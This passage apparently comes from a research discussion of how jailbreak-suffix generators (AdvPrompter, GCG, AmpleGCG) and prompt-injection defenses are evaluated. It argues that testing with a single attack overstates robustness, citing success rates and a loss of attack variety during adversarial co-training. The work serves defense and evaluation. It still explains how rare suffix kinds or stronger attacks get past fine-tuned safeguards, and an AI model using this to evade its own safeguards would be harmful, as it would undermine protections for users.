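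A low success rate for one attack implies a low rate for another only if the second rarely produces suffixes that the first almost never produces. Suppose one in 1,000 of a generator's suffixes is of a certain kind. A training set of 2,000 prompts would contain about two of them, perhaps too few for the model to learn from. If the fine-tuned model resists every other kind but remains completely vulnerable to this one, the generator's measured success rate is 0.1% per attempt, while an attacker who uses only this kind succeeds every time.

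A cause like this could explain AdvPrompter's recovery after further training, since the search favours suffixes that still work. The bound guarantees nothing for gibberish suffixes. AdvPrompter's starting model gives a 20-token GCG suffix a probability of around $10^{-99}$, so the AdvPrompter output used to train a defender almost certainly contains nothing like it. The defender may still resist such suffixes if it has learned to recognize a harmful request regardless of what follows. Alternatively, it may have learned to recognize AdvPrompter's style, which would produce the same figures in the table.

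The loss of variety in attackers makes this problem worse. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders in alternation, using an algorithm that, like AutoInject's, compares rewards within a group of attacks. Their defenders reached competitive safety and remained useful, but the attacks became less varied as training went on, and two recent techniques meant to preserve variety did not solve this. The researchers warn that the loss of variety may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks.

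Self-RedTeam seems to contradict them, since its attacker found attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity of meaning, than those found by an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Both findings can be true, because a defender that keeps learning blocks attacks that have become common and forces the attacker to look for others, but variety may still shrink during training. The methods also use different training algorithms, and an increase relative to a fixed defender does not show that the attacks were varied enough.

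Tests with a single attack have also misled developers of prompt-injection defenses. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) concludes that evaluations often overestimate how well recent defenses work or how much of the model's usefulness they preserve. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), standard GCG succeeded at most 12% of the time against Llama-3-8B defended with SecAlign, while a stronger version succeeded 88% of the time.

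For a target model fine-tuned on AdvPrompter's suffixes, the most informative additional test would be to attack it with AmpleGCG and no perplexity filter. AmpleGCG's suffixes are gibberish, so its prompts have almost nothing in common with the training data except the harmful requests. If AmpleGCG's success rate also fell, the model would have learned something about the requests. Adding AdvPrompter's suffixes to harmless requests would show whether the model had merely learned to refuse prompts with that kind of ending.
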